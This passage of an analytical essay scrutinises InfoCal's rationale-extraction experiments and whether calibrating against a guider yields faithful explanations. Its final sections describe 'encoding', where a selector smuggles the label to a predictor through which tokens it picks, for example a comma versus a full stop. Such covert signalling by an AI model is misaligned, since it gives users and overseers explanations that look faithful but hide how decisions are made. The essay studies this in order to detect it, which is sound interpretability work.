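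Readers can't easily detect such problems from the highlighted text. In a user study by Jain and colleagues, people classified texts from rationales alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On movie reviews, they were right 84% of the time with randomly chosen passages (average confidence 3.18) and 92% of the time with FRESH's passages (average confidence 3.31). Movie reviews repeat their verdict so often that even a random passage can look like a good reason. On a reading-comprehension task, people were right only 57% of the time with passages from Lei and colleagues' model, compared with 69% for FRESH, but they were no less confident.

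Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation she believes to be the model's reasoning. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation perhaps the worst outcome in that setting. A select-then-predict model could mislead her in a similar way even if the predictor received only the highlighted words. She would know which words the predictor received, but she could be wrong about why they led to the prediction if she assumed the reason was their ordinary meaning.

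## What the calibration experiments measured

Sha and colleagues first tested InfoCal on beer reviews and Chinese criminal cases, then added hate-speech posts and two more rival methods in the 2023 version. Most of the scores compare rationales with what people marked or preferred, so they measure plausibility. Only comprehensiveness and sufficiency are meant to measure faithfulness. Both need class probabilities, so Sha and colleagues computed them for the criminal cases and the posts but not for the beer reviews, where the models predict a numerical rating.

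### Agreement with annotators on beer reviews

For each aspect of the beer, the models trained on 80,000 to 90,000 rated reviews, with another 10,000 for validation. The test set was the 994 annotated BeerAdvocate reviews that Lei and colleagues had used. InfoCal's selector, predictor and guider used the same kind of recurrent network as Lei and colleagues' model and HardKuma, so the choice of network does not explain InfoCal's advantage over those two.

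Each cell of the table gives F1, precision and recall, in that order, as percentages. The models selected about 13% of the words for appearance (14% for Lei and colleagues' model) and 7% for smell and palate. Sparse IB, the method of Paranjape and colleagues, penalises selected text much as InfoCal does but has no guider and no term that favours phrases.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
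| Attention | 49.4 / 80.6 / 35.6 | 33.4 / 88.4 / 20.6 | 46.2 / 65.3 / 35.8 |
| Lei and colleagues' model | 71.2 / 96.3 / 56.5 | 54.5 / 95.1 / 38.2 | 64.3 / 80.2 / 53.6 |
| HardKuma | 78.3 / 98.1 / 65.1 | 47.5 / 96.8 / 31.5 | 63.1 / 89.8 / 48.6 |
| FRESH | 68.6 / 96.5 / 53.2 | 47.6 / 90.4 / 32.3 | 61.2 / 78.4 / 50.2 |
| Sparse IB | 68.3 / 91.3 / 54.6 | 50.0 / 90.8 / 34.5 | 62.1 / 84.3 / 49.2 |
| InfoCal | 84.0 / 98.5 / 73.2 | 61.7 / 95.6 / 45.6 | 71.7 / 89.6 / 59.8 |

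InfoCal has the highest F1 on every aspect, and nearly all of its lead over HardKuma comes from higher recall. HardKuma has the second-highest F1 on appearance, but on smell and palate the older model by Lei and colleagues is second, about 7 points behind InfoCal on each. InfoCal's error in predicting the ratings was similar to that of the other models, so its better agreement with annotators did not come with worse predictions.

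Sha and colleagues attribute the low recall of the other methods to a training goal that requires only enough words to predict the label. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) support this explanation in *Breaking Free from MMI* with the example of a review that calls the food delicious and adds that the writer likes it very much. Either statement is enough to reveal the sentiment, so a selector that has found one gains very little by adding the other. Liu, Deng and colleagues also varied the share of true rationale words in the input to a trained predictor, using reviews of beer aroma. Once most of those words were present, adding the rest hardly reduced the cross-entropy. A guider that retains more detail about the review could plausibly improve recall.

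The recall figures are hard to reconcile with the selection rates. In 1,000 words of reviews, a model that selects 7% of the words for smell picks 70. At InfoCal's precision, 67 of these are in marked passages, and if those 67 are 45.6% of all the marked words, there must be about 147 marked words. The same calculation for HardKuma gives 68 correct words and about 215 marked words. Both totals can't be right, because the annotations are the same for both methods. If there were 147 marked words, HardKuma selected only about 48 words. If there were 215, InfoCal selected about 103. In either case InfoCal's rationales would be almost 50% longer than HardKuma's, a larger difference than rounding in the selection rates can explain.

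Nearly every word that either method selects is in a marked passage. At a precision of 96%, a method can raise recall substantially only by selecting more words, so some of InfoCal's advantage may come from longer rationales rather than better-chosen ones.

There are two possible innocent explanations. First, precision and recall would be less closely related if they were averaged review by review instead of calculated from all the words pooled together. Second, Sha and colleagues took the older methods' published precision from Bastings and colleagues but retrained those methods to obtain recall. The F1 scores for the older methods may therefore combine the precision of one trained model with the recall of another, and the retrained model may have selected less text than the published one.

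The 2023 version reports two further measures of agreement, but neither adds much. The first is intersection over union, the number of words that the rationale and the annotation share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. By Sha and colleagues' definition, a rationale should count as correct if this ratio exceeds one half, and the score is the F1 over such matches. The printed values are instead what one gets by putting the overall precision $P$ and recall $R$ into

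$$\frac{1}{1/P+1/R-1}$$

For InfoCal on appearance this gives 72.4%, the printed value, and it also reproduces the other 17 entries. The second measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which should come from varying the threshold for selecting a word. But a curve with a single measured point reproduces all 18 values to within about 0.001, if it starts at perfect precision and ends at a precision of 0.1. The two measures therefore amount to one comparison with the annotators, based on precision and recall.

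### Choosing models by their rationales

Sha and colleagues trained the rival methods for 50 passes through the data, with each pass producing a new version of the model. Among the versions whose precision on the development set was at least the published value, they kept the one with the highest recall. For InfoCal, precision only had to be within 2% of the previous best. This looser threshold gives InfoCal more versions to choose from, and may admit some that gain recall by selecting more text. On smell, the chosen InfoCal model has lower precision than HardKuma.

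The rule also needs annotated rationales. InfoCal's training uses only texts and labels, but the experiments used human annotations to choose which trained model to report as InfoCal. A developer without annotations could not follow this procedure and would probably get a model whose rationales match people's less closely. Choosing the model that best matches the annotations also favours plausible rationales over faithful ones when the two conflict.

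It is also unclear which annotations Sha and colleagues used to choose their models. They describe only the 994 annotated reviews in the test set, but measuring precision and recall on a development set requires annotations there too. They plot both measures for smell after each training pass, labelling the data "test set" in the 2021 caption and "valid set" in the 2023 caption. If they used the test reviews to choose models, the scores are too high for every method chosen this way, and the bias would be largest for the method with the most versions to choose from. The search ranges for InfoCal's four loss weights contain 12,100 combinations, but Sha and colleagues don't report how many they tried.

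The paper reports a significance test for the improvement in recall, with $p<0.01$, but doesn't say whether the test compares individual reviews or repeated training runs. If it compares reviews, the improvement could be statistically reliable for one pair of trained models and still disappear when the models are retrained from another random starting point.

### Which parts of InfoCal helped

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. Sha and colleagues tuned each version below to select the same share of words as the full method.

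| Version | Appearance F1 | Smell F1 | Palate F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoCal | 84.0 | 61.7 | 71.7 |
| HardKuma-style penalty instead of the language-model term | 82.8 | 58.5 | 69.5 |
| No adversarial part | 79.9 | 50.5 | 65.2 |
| INVASE-style comparison instead of the discriminator | 68.9 | 51.6 | 54.1 |
| No language-model term | 65.0 | 47.1 | 60.4 |

Removing the adversarial part lowers F1 by 4.1 to 11.2 points. Removing the language-model term lowers it more on every aspect, by 11.3 to 19.0 points. Without that term, precision on appearance drops from 98.5% to 79.8%, about the same as selecting the words with the highest attention.

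However, most of that loss comes from having no preference for phrases. Replacing the language-model term with HardKuma's penalty, which treats all neighbouring words alike, lowers performance by only 1.2 to 3.2 points. Scoring each join with a language model is therefore a modest improvement over a much simpler penalty. Sha and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a review in which Lei and colleagues' model selects "and" and HardKuma selects "with", apparently just because these words are next to informative ones.

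The guider also seems to depend on the language model term. Without that term, InfoCal scores below Sparse IB on all three aspects, even though InfoCal has a guider and Sparse IB does not. The two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the guider's effect, but it suggests that calibration alone does not produce good agreement with annotators.

The ablation does not isolate the discriminator's effect, because it also removes the guider. It drops what Sha and colleagues call the adversarial loss, which is the sum of the generator loss, the guider's label loss and the limit on the guider's vector. The guider and predictor share an output layer, so the guider might help just by training that layer on full reviews, without any matching of feature vectors. Keeping the guider but setting the generator loss's weight $\lambda_g$ to zero would test this, but the search range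 for that weight started at 0.2.

The INVASE-style version replaces the discriminator with a penalty on the difference between the selector-predictor model's cross-entropy and the guider's. It performs much worse on appearance and palate than the model with no guider. Sha and colleagues conclude that their calibration is better for recall, which is true of the two versions they built. But the comparison is a weak test of INVASE, which uses its baseline to reduce a kind of noise that InfoCal's differentiable masks do not have. Minimising the difference may even be harmful if the penalty also trains the guider, because training can then reduce the difference by making the guider worse.

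InfoCal's F1 of 84.0 on beer reviews is best read as a historical result, since later scores may come from different set-ups and not be directly comparable. Liu and colleagues report that their method, which selects the words that a network can make most use of, finds better rationales than the maximum mutual information criterion and several improved variants of it. Their experiments also include beer reviews, but they predict a class rather than a rating, and a penalty pulls the share of selected words towards a preset level. They use BERT, a pretrained language model, as well as smaller recurrent networks. Their method was comparable to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and sometimes better, so large language models have not made small extractors obsolete, at least on these tasks.

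### Accuracy on criminal cases

The criminal cases come from CAIL2018, a collection published by the Supreme People's Court of China. Sha and colleagues used two sets, one of 113,536 cases and one of 1,594,291. They used separate models to predict the relevant law article, the charge and the sentence length from each case description, dividing sentence length into 11 intervals. They left out cases with several charges or law articles, as well as charges and articles that occur fewer than 100 times, though a real court would have to deal with both.

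The table shows charge prediction accuracy. A model that reads the full text is an ordinary classifier and extracts no rationale. The full-text version of InfoCal omits the adversarial part and the penalty on selected words.

| Model | Smaller set, full text | Smaller set, rationale | Larger set, full text | Larger set, rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' model | 0.810 | 0.761 | 0.857 | 0.848 |
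| HardKuma | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.907 | 0.892 |
| FRESH | – | 0.790 | – | 0.902 |
| Sparse IB | – | 0.769 | – | 0.852 |
| InfoCal without the adversarial part | – | 0.845 | – | 0.954 |
| InfoCal | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.957 | 0.955 |

On the smaller set, InfoCal is more accurate with 14% of the words than Lei and colleagues' model or HardKuma with all of them. Sha and colleagues take this as a sign that the selected words are very important to the prediction. But InfoCal's full-text version also beats the other full-text versions, by about 4 points on the smaller set and by 5 to 10 points on the larger one. The full-text versions don't select words, so this difference must come from some other aspect of the models or their training. On the larger set, the difference accounts for most of InfoCal's advantage.

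It is fairer to compare how much accuracy each method loses when it has to rely on a rationale. On the smaller set, Lei and colleagues' model loses 4.9 points, HardKuma 3.3 and InfoCal only 0.1. InfoCal's small loss suggests that the charge rarely depends on more than a few phrases. On the larger set, InfoCal loses 0.2 points, Lei and colleagues' model 0.9 and HardKuma 1.5, but these results are harder to interpret because InfoCal selects 20% of the words and the other two select 14%.

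The adversarial part contributes very little to accuracy. Without it, InfoCal still reaches 0.845 on the smaller set and 0.954 on the larger one. The effect is similarly small for law articles and sentences, at no more than 0.8 points. Even with the adversarial part, InfoCal was less accurate at predicting charges than the best model that learned all three tasks together, which reached 0.887 and 0.977. (Sha and colleagues also report macro-averaged precision, recall and F1. Many of the F1 scores are higher than the average of the precision and recall next to them, which is impossible if all three use the same averaging, so accuracy is the safer figure.)

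Accuracy measures neither plausibility nor faithfulness. A selector that conveyed the charge by which punctuation marks it selected could also lose only 0.1 points in accuracy.

### Comprehensiveness and negative sufficiency

CAIL2018 has no annotated rationales, so the 2023 version uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency instead:

| Task | Lei and colleagues' model: comp. / suff. | HardKuma: comp. / suff. | InfoCal: comp. / suff. |
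|---|---|---|---|
| Law articles | 0.231 / 0.005 | 0.304 / −0.021 | 0.395 / −0.056 |
| Charges | 0.243 / 0.002 | 0.312 / −0.034 | 0.425 / −0.067 |
| Sentences | 0.132 / 0.017 | 0.165 / 0.009 | 0.203 / 0.005 |

Removing InfoCal's rationale lowers the probability of the predicted charge by 0.425 on average, compared with 0.312 for HardKuma. This is the best evidence in the experiments that the model depends on its rationales. One might expect a smaller drop, because case descriptions can repeat the evidence. In a rape case that Sha and colleagues print, the description states the violent act twice, once as the prosecution's allegation and again as the court's finding.

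However, Sha and colleagues do not specify which network reads the full text and the text without the rationale. If it is the predictor, both inputs are roughly six or seven times as long as the rationales it learned from. They also don't say which set of cases the scores come from. If it is the larger set, InfoCal removed 20% of the words and its rivals 14%, and that difference alone would tend to raise InfoCal's comprehensiveness score. They report no comparison with removing random passages of the same length.

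How much probability a model can lose also depends on its initial confidence. A classifier that gives the right charge a probability of 0.95 can lose more than one that gives it 0.70. InfoCal is the more accurate classifier, so it may simply have started with higher probabilities.

A negative sufficiency means that the model gives its prediction a higher probability when it sees only the rationale than when it sees the full text. With a sufficiency of −0.067, a model that gave its predicted charge a probability of 0.80 from the full text would give it about 0.87 from the rationale. Sha and colleagues treat lower values as better without qualification, and by that standard InfoCal has the best score on all three tasks.

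Whether a rise in confidence is good depends on what caused it. Suppose a model gives theft a probability of 0.80 in Zhang's case because the mention of a dormitory makes burglary a real possibility. When the model sees only "he stole a VIVO X9", the probability rises to 0.87. The rationale is convincing, but it leaves out a detail that counted against the prediction, so a user would think the case was clearer than the model found it from the full text. Alternatively, the predictor might be less confident on full texts because they are unlike its training data, in which case the rise reveals little about the rationale.

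If a faithful rationale should reproduce the full-text prediction, the ideal score is zero. By that standard, Lei and colleagues' model is the closest to ideal for law articles and charges, at 0.005 and 0.002, and InfoCal is the furthest. InfoCal is still the closest for sentences. This ranking is uncertain because large positive and negative differences on individual cases can cancel out in the average. The average absolute difference would have been a better measure.

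The table also omits the version of InfoCal without the adversarial part. InfoCal differs from HardKuma in its guider, its language-model term, its penalty for selecting words and how it samples masks. Any of these could have produced the better scores, so the results do not show that calibration made the rationales more faithful.

### Ratings by six students

The 2021 version relies on human judgement for the criminal cases. Six undergraduates at Peking University rated rationales for 300 examples of each task, in shuffled order. They scored usefulness, completeness and fluency from 1 to 5.

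| Task | Lei and colleagues' model: useful / complete / fluent | HardKuma: useful / complete / fluent | InfoCal: useful / complete / fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law articles | 4.71 / 2.46 / 3.45 | 4.65 / 3.21 / 3.78 | 4.72 / 3.78 / 4.02 |
| Charges | 3.67 / 2.35 / 3.45 | 4.01 / 3.26 / 3.44 | 4.65 / 3.89 / 4.23 |
| Sentences | 3.35 / 2.76 / 3.55 | 3.84 / 2.97 / 3.76 | 4.21 / 3.43 / 3.97 |

InfoCal has the highest average in every comparison, although the difference in usefulness is negligible for law articles. Completeness improves more consistently, in line with the higher recall on beer reviews. A completeness score of 4 means that the rationale leaves out only a few relevant words, and InfoCal comes close to this for law articles and charges. The students agreed well with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.79 and 0.94, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement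 no better than chance.

All three ratings measure plausibility. The students judged whether the words were useful and sufficient to explain the "ground-truth label" (the correct one). InfoCal gets about 15% of the charges wrong on the smaller set, and in those cases a high rating gives no information about why the model made its prediction. Sha and colleagues could have learned more about the model by asking the students to guess its prediction from the rationale.

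The scales for usefulness and completeness also overlap, because the top score on both requires the student to be able to give the correct label from the selected words alone. Students may therefore have lowered both scores for the same missing phrase, or given a short rationale a 5 on both scales even though it omitted a second piece of evidence.

### Hate speech

HateXplain contains 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and marked the words that justified a hateful or offensive label. Sha and colleagues excluded 919 posts for which the three annotators each chose a different label. The HateXplain evaluation is the only one of the three with both human rationales and class probabilities, so it allows a direct comparison between plausibility and measured faithfulness.

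| Method | Accuracy | Token F1 | Overlap F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with attention | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.130 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT with LIME | 0.690 | 0.468 | 0.118 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| Lei and colleagues' model | 0.597 | 0.482 | 0.138 | 0.668 | 0.324 | 0.003 |
| HardKuma | 0.594 | 0.485 | 0.152 | 0.672 | 0.406 | −0.022 |
| Sparse IB | 0.602 | 0.486 | 0.145 | 0.670 | 0.389 | 0.001 |
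| InfoCal | 0.630 | 0.493 | 0.206 | 0.680 | 0.436 | −0.097 |

Token F1 counts individual words, while overlap F1 uses the stricter test based on intersection over union. Both measure plausibility, as does AUPRC.

InfoCal does better than the other three selector-predictor models on every measure, assuming that lower sufficiency is always better. But it leads HardKuma in token F1 by only 0.8 percentage points here, compared with 5.7 to 14.2 on the beer reviews. Its advantage in overlap F1 is larger, though a score of 0.206 means that most rationales still fail to match an annotation.

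BERT is 6 points more accurate than InfoCal and has slightly higher token F1. Sha and colleagues describe InfoCal's AUPRC as state of the art, but in their results it is 0.680, well below BERT's 0.778 with attention and 0.747 with LIME. They reasonably attribute BERT's better classification to its pretraining on large amounts of text. InfoCal's networks had no pretraining of this kind, so the comparison cannot show whether built-in rationales are better than post-hoc ones. Testing that would require giving InfoCal a BERT selector, predictor and guider.

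The posts are also difficult material for InfoCal's preference for fluent phrases, because they are much less predictable than the beer reviews. Sha and colleagues measured predictability using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a language model is choosing between at each step. KenLM, a standard model, had a perplexity of 66 on the reviews and 413 on the posts. They report 44 and 165 for their own language model, but these values may not be comparable with KenLM's, because perplexity normally requires probabilities that sum to one over the vocabulary and this model's scores do not.

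InfoCal's comprehensiveness of 0.436 is the same as that of LIME on BERT and slightly below that of attention. Rationale length could also affect this comparison, because the attention rationales consist of the five highest-scoring words in each post and the results do not include the length of InfoCal's rationales. On sufficiency, InfoCal again has the most negative value and is the furthest from zero, while Sparse IB scores 0.001. A user who wanted rationales that reproduce, on average, the model's confidence on the full post would prefer Sparse IB. As with the criminal cases, the results do not include a version of InfoCal without the guider, so only the beer review experiments isolate the effect of calibration on rationales, and those measured agreement with people.

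## Whether matching the guider makes a rationale faithful

InfoCal's agreement with annotators doesn't show whether its rationales are faithful, but the calibration might be a reason to think they are. Published descriptions of the method disagree about this. Sha and colleagues claim that the guider's detailed information lets the selector extract more complete rationales, but they don't claim that the rationales are faithful. In their ethical statement, they write that they "do not currently guarantee the faithfulness" of the explanations, and that nobody should use the legal model on real cases.

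Luo and colleagues go further in their survey, writing that InfoCal achieves faithful rationales by bringing the final prediction vectors of its two models close together. Elsewhere in the survey, they distinguish faithfulness from fidelity, which is how well an interpretable method approximates a black-box model. They note that the notion of fidelity rests on the assumption that a model which approximates another well also reasons similarly. Their claim about InfoCal needs the same assumption, but they don't defend it there.

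Neither paper sets out the whole argument. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. The guider's feature vector contains just enough information to predict the label.
2. If the discriminator cannot distinguish the predictor's vectors from the guider's, the two sets contain the same information.
3. The predictor receives only the selected words, so the selector must have chosen the words that carry this information.
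4. The rationale therefore shows which words the prediction depends on.

Sha and colleagues' reasoning covers only the choice of words, and the conclusion about faithfulness comes from the survey. Most of the objections below follow from the printed formulas, and Sha and colleagues did not test these objections on trained models.

### The amount of information and its source

The bottleneck penalty on the guider depends only on the mean and spread of each entry in the guider's vector, so it limits how much information the vector retains but not which words that information comes from.

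In the full description of his case that Sha and colleagues print, Zhang hides the "stolen goods" in his locker the next morning. A guider could therefore recognise theft from either "he stole a VIVO X9" or "the stolen goods". If each phrase would give an entry a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5, the penalty is 2.32 nats and the label loss is the same whichever phrase the guider uses.

Two guiders could produce identical vectors for every training text, one by using the act ("he stole a VIVO X9") and the other by using the later mention of stolen goods. The guider affects the selector only through the discriminator and the shared output layer, and both depend on the guider's vectors, not on how it computed them. The selector would therefore learn the same rationales with either guider. If it highlighted the act, the rationale would be faithful to only the first guider. The guiders do differ,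 since deleting the act from the text would change only the first one's prediction.

The idea of "just enough" information is also in tension with that of "more complete" rationales. A vector with just enough information for the label need not include a second piece of evidence, so calibration does no more than the label loss to make the selector include one. If the guider does supply the detail that Sha and colleagues credit for the higher recall, its vector must contain more than the label requires. That is quite possible, since the penalty has a weight of only 0.1 on the beer reviews, but it means giving up the first step of the argument.

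### Two reviews that swap vectors

The discriminator has no information about which text a vector came from, so it can only compare the two models' vectors as collections. In a toy example of what this allows, two positive reviews both praise a beer's "deep amber" colour and its "thick foam". Each vector has two entries, and the example omits the guider's random noise. The output layer uses only the first entry, and a value of 2 gives "positive" a probability of 0.88. The second entry is 1 if the model relied on the colour and −1 if it relied on the foam.

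| Review | Phrase the guider relied on | Guider's vector | Phrase the selector chose | Predictor's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "deep amber" | (2, 1) | "thick foam" | (2, −1) |
| B | "thick foam" | (2, −1) | "deep amber" | (2, 1) |

The discriminator receives (2, 1) once and (2, −1) once from each model. Under the usual discriminator loss, its best output is 0.5 for both vectors, so the generator loss is 0.69. The generator loss and the label losses would be the same if each predictor vector had matched the guider's vector for the same review. Yet in both reviews, the selector chose the phrase that the guider did not rely on. A penalty on the squared distance between the two vectors for each review would detect the problem, because the squared distance is 4 instead of 0.

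A complete reversal like this is unlikely in practice. But suppose many reviews praise both features, and the guider relies on the colour in half of them. A selector that chose between the phrases by coin toss would produce the same mix of vectors but agree with the guider only half the time. Giving both models the same architecture, as InfoCal does, would not prevent this, because in the toy case the predictor treats "deep amber" and "thick foam" as the guider does and only the selection differs.

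A stronger bottleneck would not fix this either. It would remove the second entry, which does not help predict the label. Both reviews would then have the same vector whichever phrase the selector chose, so even a perfect match on every review would not show which phrase the guider had used.

The same problem affects the method most closely related to InfoCal. *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses no discriminator. Instead, it computes the average, variance and higher moments up to the fifth of each feature over a batch of texts, and penalises differences between the full texts and the rationales. In the toy case, both sets of vectors have an average of (2, 0) and identical higher moments, so the penalty is zero.

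Huang and colleagues add a second penalty that does compare texts one by one. It pulls the label probabilities from each rationale towards those of a teacher model given the full text. This would penalise a rationale that yields a probability of 0.60 for "positive" when the full review yields 0.88, but not the swap, where all the probabilities are 0.88.

### A match without a better selection

The generator loss trains both the selector and the predictor, so the vectors can come to match while the selected words stay the same.

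Suppose the guider's vector has a single entry, 2 for positive reviews and −2 for negative ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Suppose also that in 20% of the reviews of each kind, the selector picks words that suggest the wrong sentiment. A predictor trained only on the label loss should output 1.39 or −1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80 for the suggested sentiment. A discriminator can easily distinguish these values from the guider's.

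The predictor can remove the difference by increasing its weights until its outputs are 2 and −2. Half of its vectors now have each value, just like the guider's, so the discriminator can do no better than chance. But the selector still selects the same words, and the predictor still gets one review in five wrong. The average label loss has risen only from 0.50 to 0.53. The predictor has also become overconfident, since it now gives a probability of 0.88 to predictions that are right 80% of the time.

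In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a related objection to Huang and colleagues' method. They argue that aligning two predictors' outputs does not necessarily align their inputs. The example above extends this objection to feature vectors.

In Huang and colleagues' training procedure, matching affects selection only indirectly, because the matching penalties update the classifier and not the selector. Even so, adding the penalties to CAR, which extracts a separate rationale for each label, improved agreement with annotators. On beer reviews, F1 rose from 59.9 to 64.7 for appearance, from 40.1 to 54.3 for aroma and from 50.9 to 51.7 for palate.

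Huang and colleagues argue that the selector must have improved, because F1 measures the selected words. This is correct, but the selector probably improved by learning from a better predictor. In that case, the predictor produced the match with the guider, and the better rationales were a side effect. InfoCal's generator loss updates the selector and the predictor together, so its results can't show how much each contributed to the match. Huang and colleagues also describe their method as improving faithfulness, although F1 against human annotations measures plausibility.

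### What the labels and the recall gains support

A defender of the argument could reply that the discriminator operates alongside the label losses and the shared output layer, which tie each text to its class. In the toy case, giving a positive review the vector of a negative one would lower the probability of the correct label from 0.88 to 0.12 and raise the label loss from 0.13 to 2.13, so training would strongly discourage it.

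This reply restricts swaps to texts with the same label, and the restriction is tighter when the labels are more specific. A label that identifies one of 122 criminal charges gives much more information about a text than one that marks a review as positive or negative. But if the 113,536 cases in the smaller legal dataset were spread evenly over those charges, each charge would have about 930 cases, which could exchange vectors with one another without affecting the label losses. Although the labels give good reason to expect that the rationale leads to the right charge, they give no reason to expect that the selector and the guider rely on the same phrase when a case contains several that would lead to it.

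Recall on the beer reviews fell by 5 to 11 points when Sha and colleagues removed the adversarial part. This is evidence for their own claim about completeness, subject to the doubts about rationale length and about what the ablation removed, but it is not evidence for the survey's claim. If annotators mark both the colour and the foam but the guider relied only on the colour, adding the foam to the rationale raises recall but makes the rationale a less accurate account of what the guider used.

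### Faithful to the guider or to the predictor

Even if every step of the argument were sound, it would connect the rationale only to the guider. InfoCal drops the guider after training, and users get their labels from the predictor.

The predictor depends on the selected words with or without calibration. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this property to Lei and colleagues' design, which has no guider. Matching the vectors also does not limit how other words influence the label through the selector.

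Faithfulness to the guider would matter if someone used the guider for predictions and the selector only to explain them. Sha and colleagues encourage this comparison to some extent in the 2021 paper by describing the selector-predictor model as learning to "mimic a typical neural model" while also providing rationales. A court might prefer to use the guider for predictions because it reads the whole case. But the rationale would then be a post-hoc explanation of a separate model, and the possibility of a swap would be a serious problem.

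### Copying the selection itself

A more direct way to make two models rely on the same words is to train one to copy the other's selection. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, do this with REKD (rationale extraction with knowledge distillation). They first train a large selector-predictor model as the teacher. A smaller one, the student, then learns from the labels and from the teacher's selections and predictions.

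For each word, the teacher and the student each have a probability of selecting it and a probability of leaving it out. REKD penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions and adds up the results over the text. If the teacher selects "stole" with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.1, the penalty for that word is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.9}=1.76\text{ nats}$$

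If the teacher and student agree, the loss is zero. The actual loss also includes Gumbel noise and a temperature that falls from 5 to 0.1 during training. In the toy case with the two beer reviews, suppose the teacher gives 0.9 to each word of one phrase and 0.1 to each word of the other, and the student reverses this. The four words then add 7.03 nats to the loss for each review. REKD would therefore detect a swap that leaves InfoCal's losses unchanged, and the penalty would come from the swapped words.

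Dai and Goebel tested the method on movie reviews and on images, which they divided into 196 patches so that the selector could choose patches instead of words. With about 10% of each movie review, REKD raised the accuracy of their smallest language model from 86.3% to 89.2%. The gains were larger on the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10, where the models used about 15% of the patches:

| What the student learned from the teacher | Small model | Tiny model |
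|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.9% | 79.7% |
| Predictions only | 70.2% | 65.0% |
| Selections only | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Selections and predictions | 96.8% | 93.6% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the teacher's selections. Students that learned only from the teacher's predictions did much worse than students with no teacher, so matching a better model's outputs did not lead them to good selections. This fits the objection that we can infer little about inputs from a match in outputs. But it is weak evidence about InfoCal, because InfoCal matches feature vectors, not label probabilities, and Huang and colleagues found that matching outputs did improve rationales on text.

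Dai and Goebel measure success by accuracy at a fixed rationale length. They reject agreement with annotators as an objective measure, using the example of a model that predicts cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report. Highlighting the hospital's name would be truthful and would warn a doctor not to rely on the prediction, but it would score badly against human annotations. They are right, although accuracy doesn't measure faithfulness either. They also don't report how often the student and the teacher select the same words, which would be the most direct check that the copying worked.

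If the student selects the same words as the teacher, its rationale correctly describes what the teacher's predictor received, but the two predictors may still use those words differently. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that a selector and predictor can develop a covert code. They expect a validated teacher to restrict the student's freedom to do this, but the student could presumably learn such a code from a teacher that already used one. REKD also cannot be added directly to InfoCal, because the guider reads the full text and makes no selection to copy. A developer would first have to estimate which words the guider relied on, for instance with LIME, and the rationale could be no more faithful to the guider than those estimates.

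### Experiments that would decide the matter

A few experiments could show how much these objections matter for trained InfoCal models.

The possibility of swaps is the easiest to test. For each text, a researcher could find the guider vector closest to the predictor's vector among texts with the same label, and count how often both vectors come from the same text. The guider's means would be better for this than its noisy samples. With 930 cases for a charge, random matching would succeed about 0.1% of the time. A rate near that would mean that the discriminator had matched the classes but not the individual cases. A high rate would largely answer the objection about swaps, but it would not show that the guider and the predictor had used the same words.

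A researcher could test whether the match requires better selections by freezing the selector partway through training and continuing to train the predictor against the discriminator. If the vectors then matched as closely as they do in normal training, the match would not be evidence that the selector had improved.

To check whether rationales are faithful to the guider, a researcher needs to test the guider itself, for example by comparing its comprehensiveness scores for the rationales with those for random passages of the same length. In a case like Zhang's, they would also need to delete "he stole a VIVO X9" and "the stolen goods" separately and then together.

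The most decisive experiment would control which words the guider can use. A researcher could add two artificial marker words that predict the label equally well to the training texts, then train two versions of InfoCal. The guider would receive only the first marker in one version and only the second in the other, while the selector and predictor would always receive both. Each version would need many training runs, because which marker the selector prefers might depend on its random starting weights. If the two guiders produced the same vectors, the formulas imply that the selector should choose each marker equally often in both versions. If it did, the rationale would not show which marker the guider had used, and the survey's reading would be wrong for these models. If the selector instead consistently chose the marker that its guider had received, calibration would be passing on something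 about the source of the guider's information that the analysis above has missed.

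## When the selection itself gives away the answer

The objections to calibration were about which of several informative phrases a selector picks. But a selector can also pick uninformative words and still lead the predictor to the right label.

Suppose a selector reads a whole beer review, classifies it as positive or negative, and then selects one comma if it is positive or one full stop if it is negative. The predictor receives only that punctuation mark. Training rewards it for predicting the label, so it learns that a comma means positive and a full stop means negative. If the selector classifies every review correctly, the predictor is right every time. This is encoding, in which the label reaches the predictor through which text is selected rather than what that text means.

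In *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, Holvoet (2025) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with a code of this kind. They also describe codes based on the position or number of the selected words. These would be harder to notice because the words themselves could look sensible.

The usual training losses do not discourage using the comma as a code for the label. Suppose the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 when it receives the right punctuation mark, and 0.95 when it receives "a gorgeous deep amber colour". The label loss is 0.01 for the mark and 0.05 for the phrase. Lei and colleagues' penalties are also lower for the mark, at $\lambda_1+2\lambda_2$ compared with $5\lambda_1+2\lambda_2$ for the phrase.

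It also gets the highest possible score on the maximum mutual information criterion. Nearly every review contains both marks, so the presence of a comma doesn't help predict the label. But the $Z$ in $I(Z;Y)$ is the selected rationale, and the selected mark completely determines the label. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the mutual information is 0.69 nats, the maximum.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this difference into a definition. Let $x_v$ be the words at a set of positions $v$, and let $E_v$ be the event that the selector chooses exactly those positions. An explanation encodes if, for some selections,

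$$P(Y\mid x_v,E_v)\neq P(Y\mid x_v)$$

In the example, a review whose twelfth token is a comma has about a 0.50 probability of being positive, but that probability rises to 1 if the selector picked the comma.

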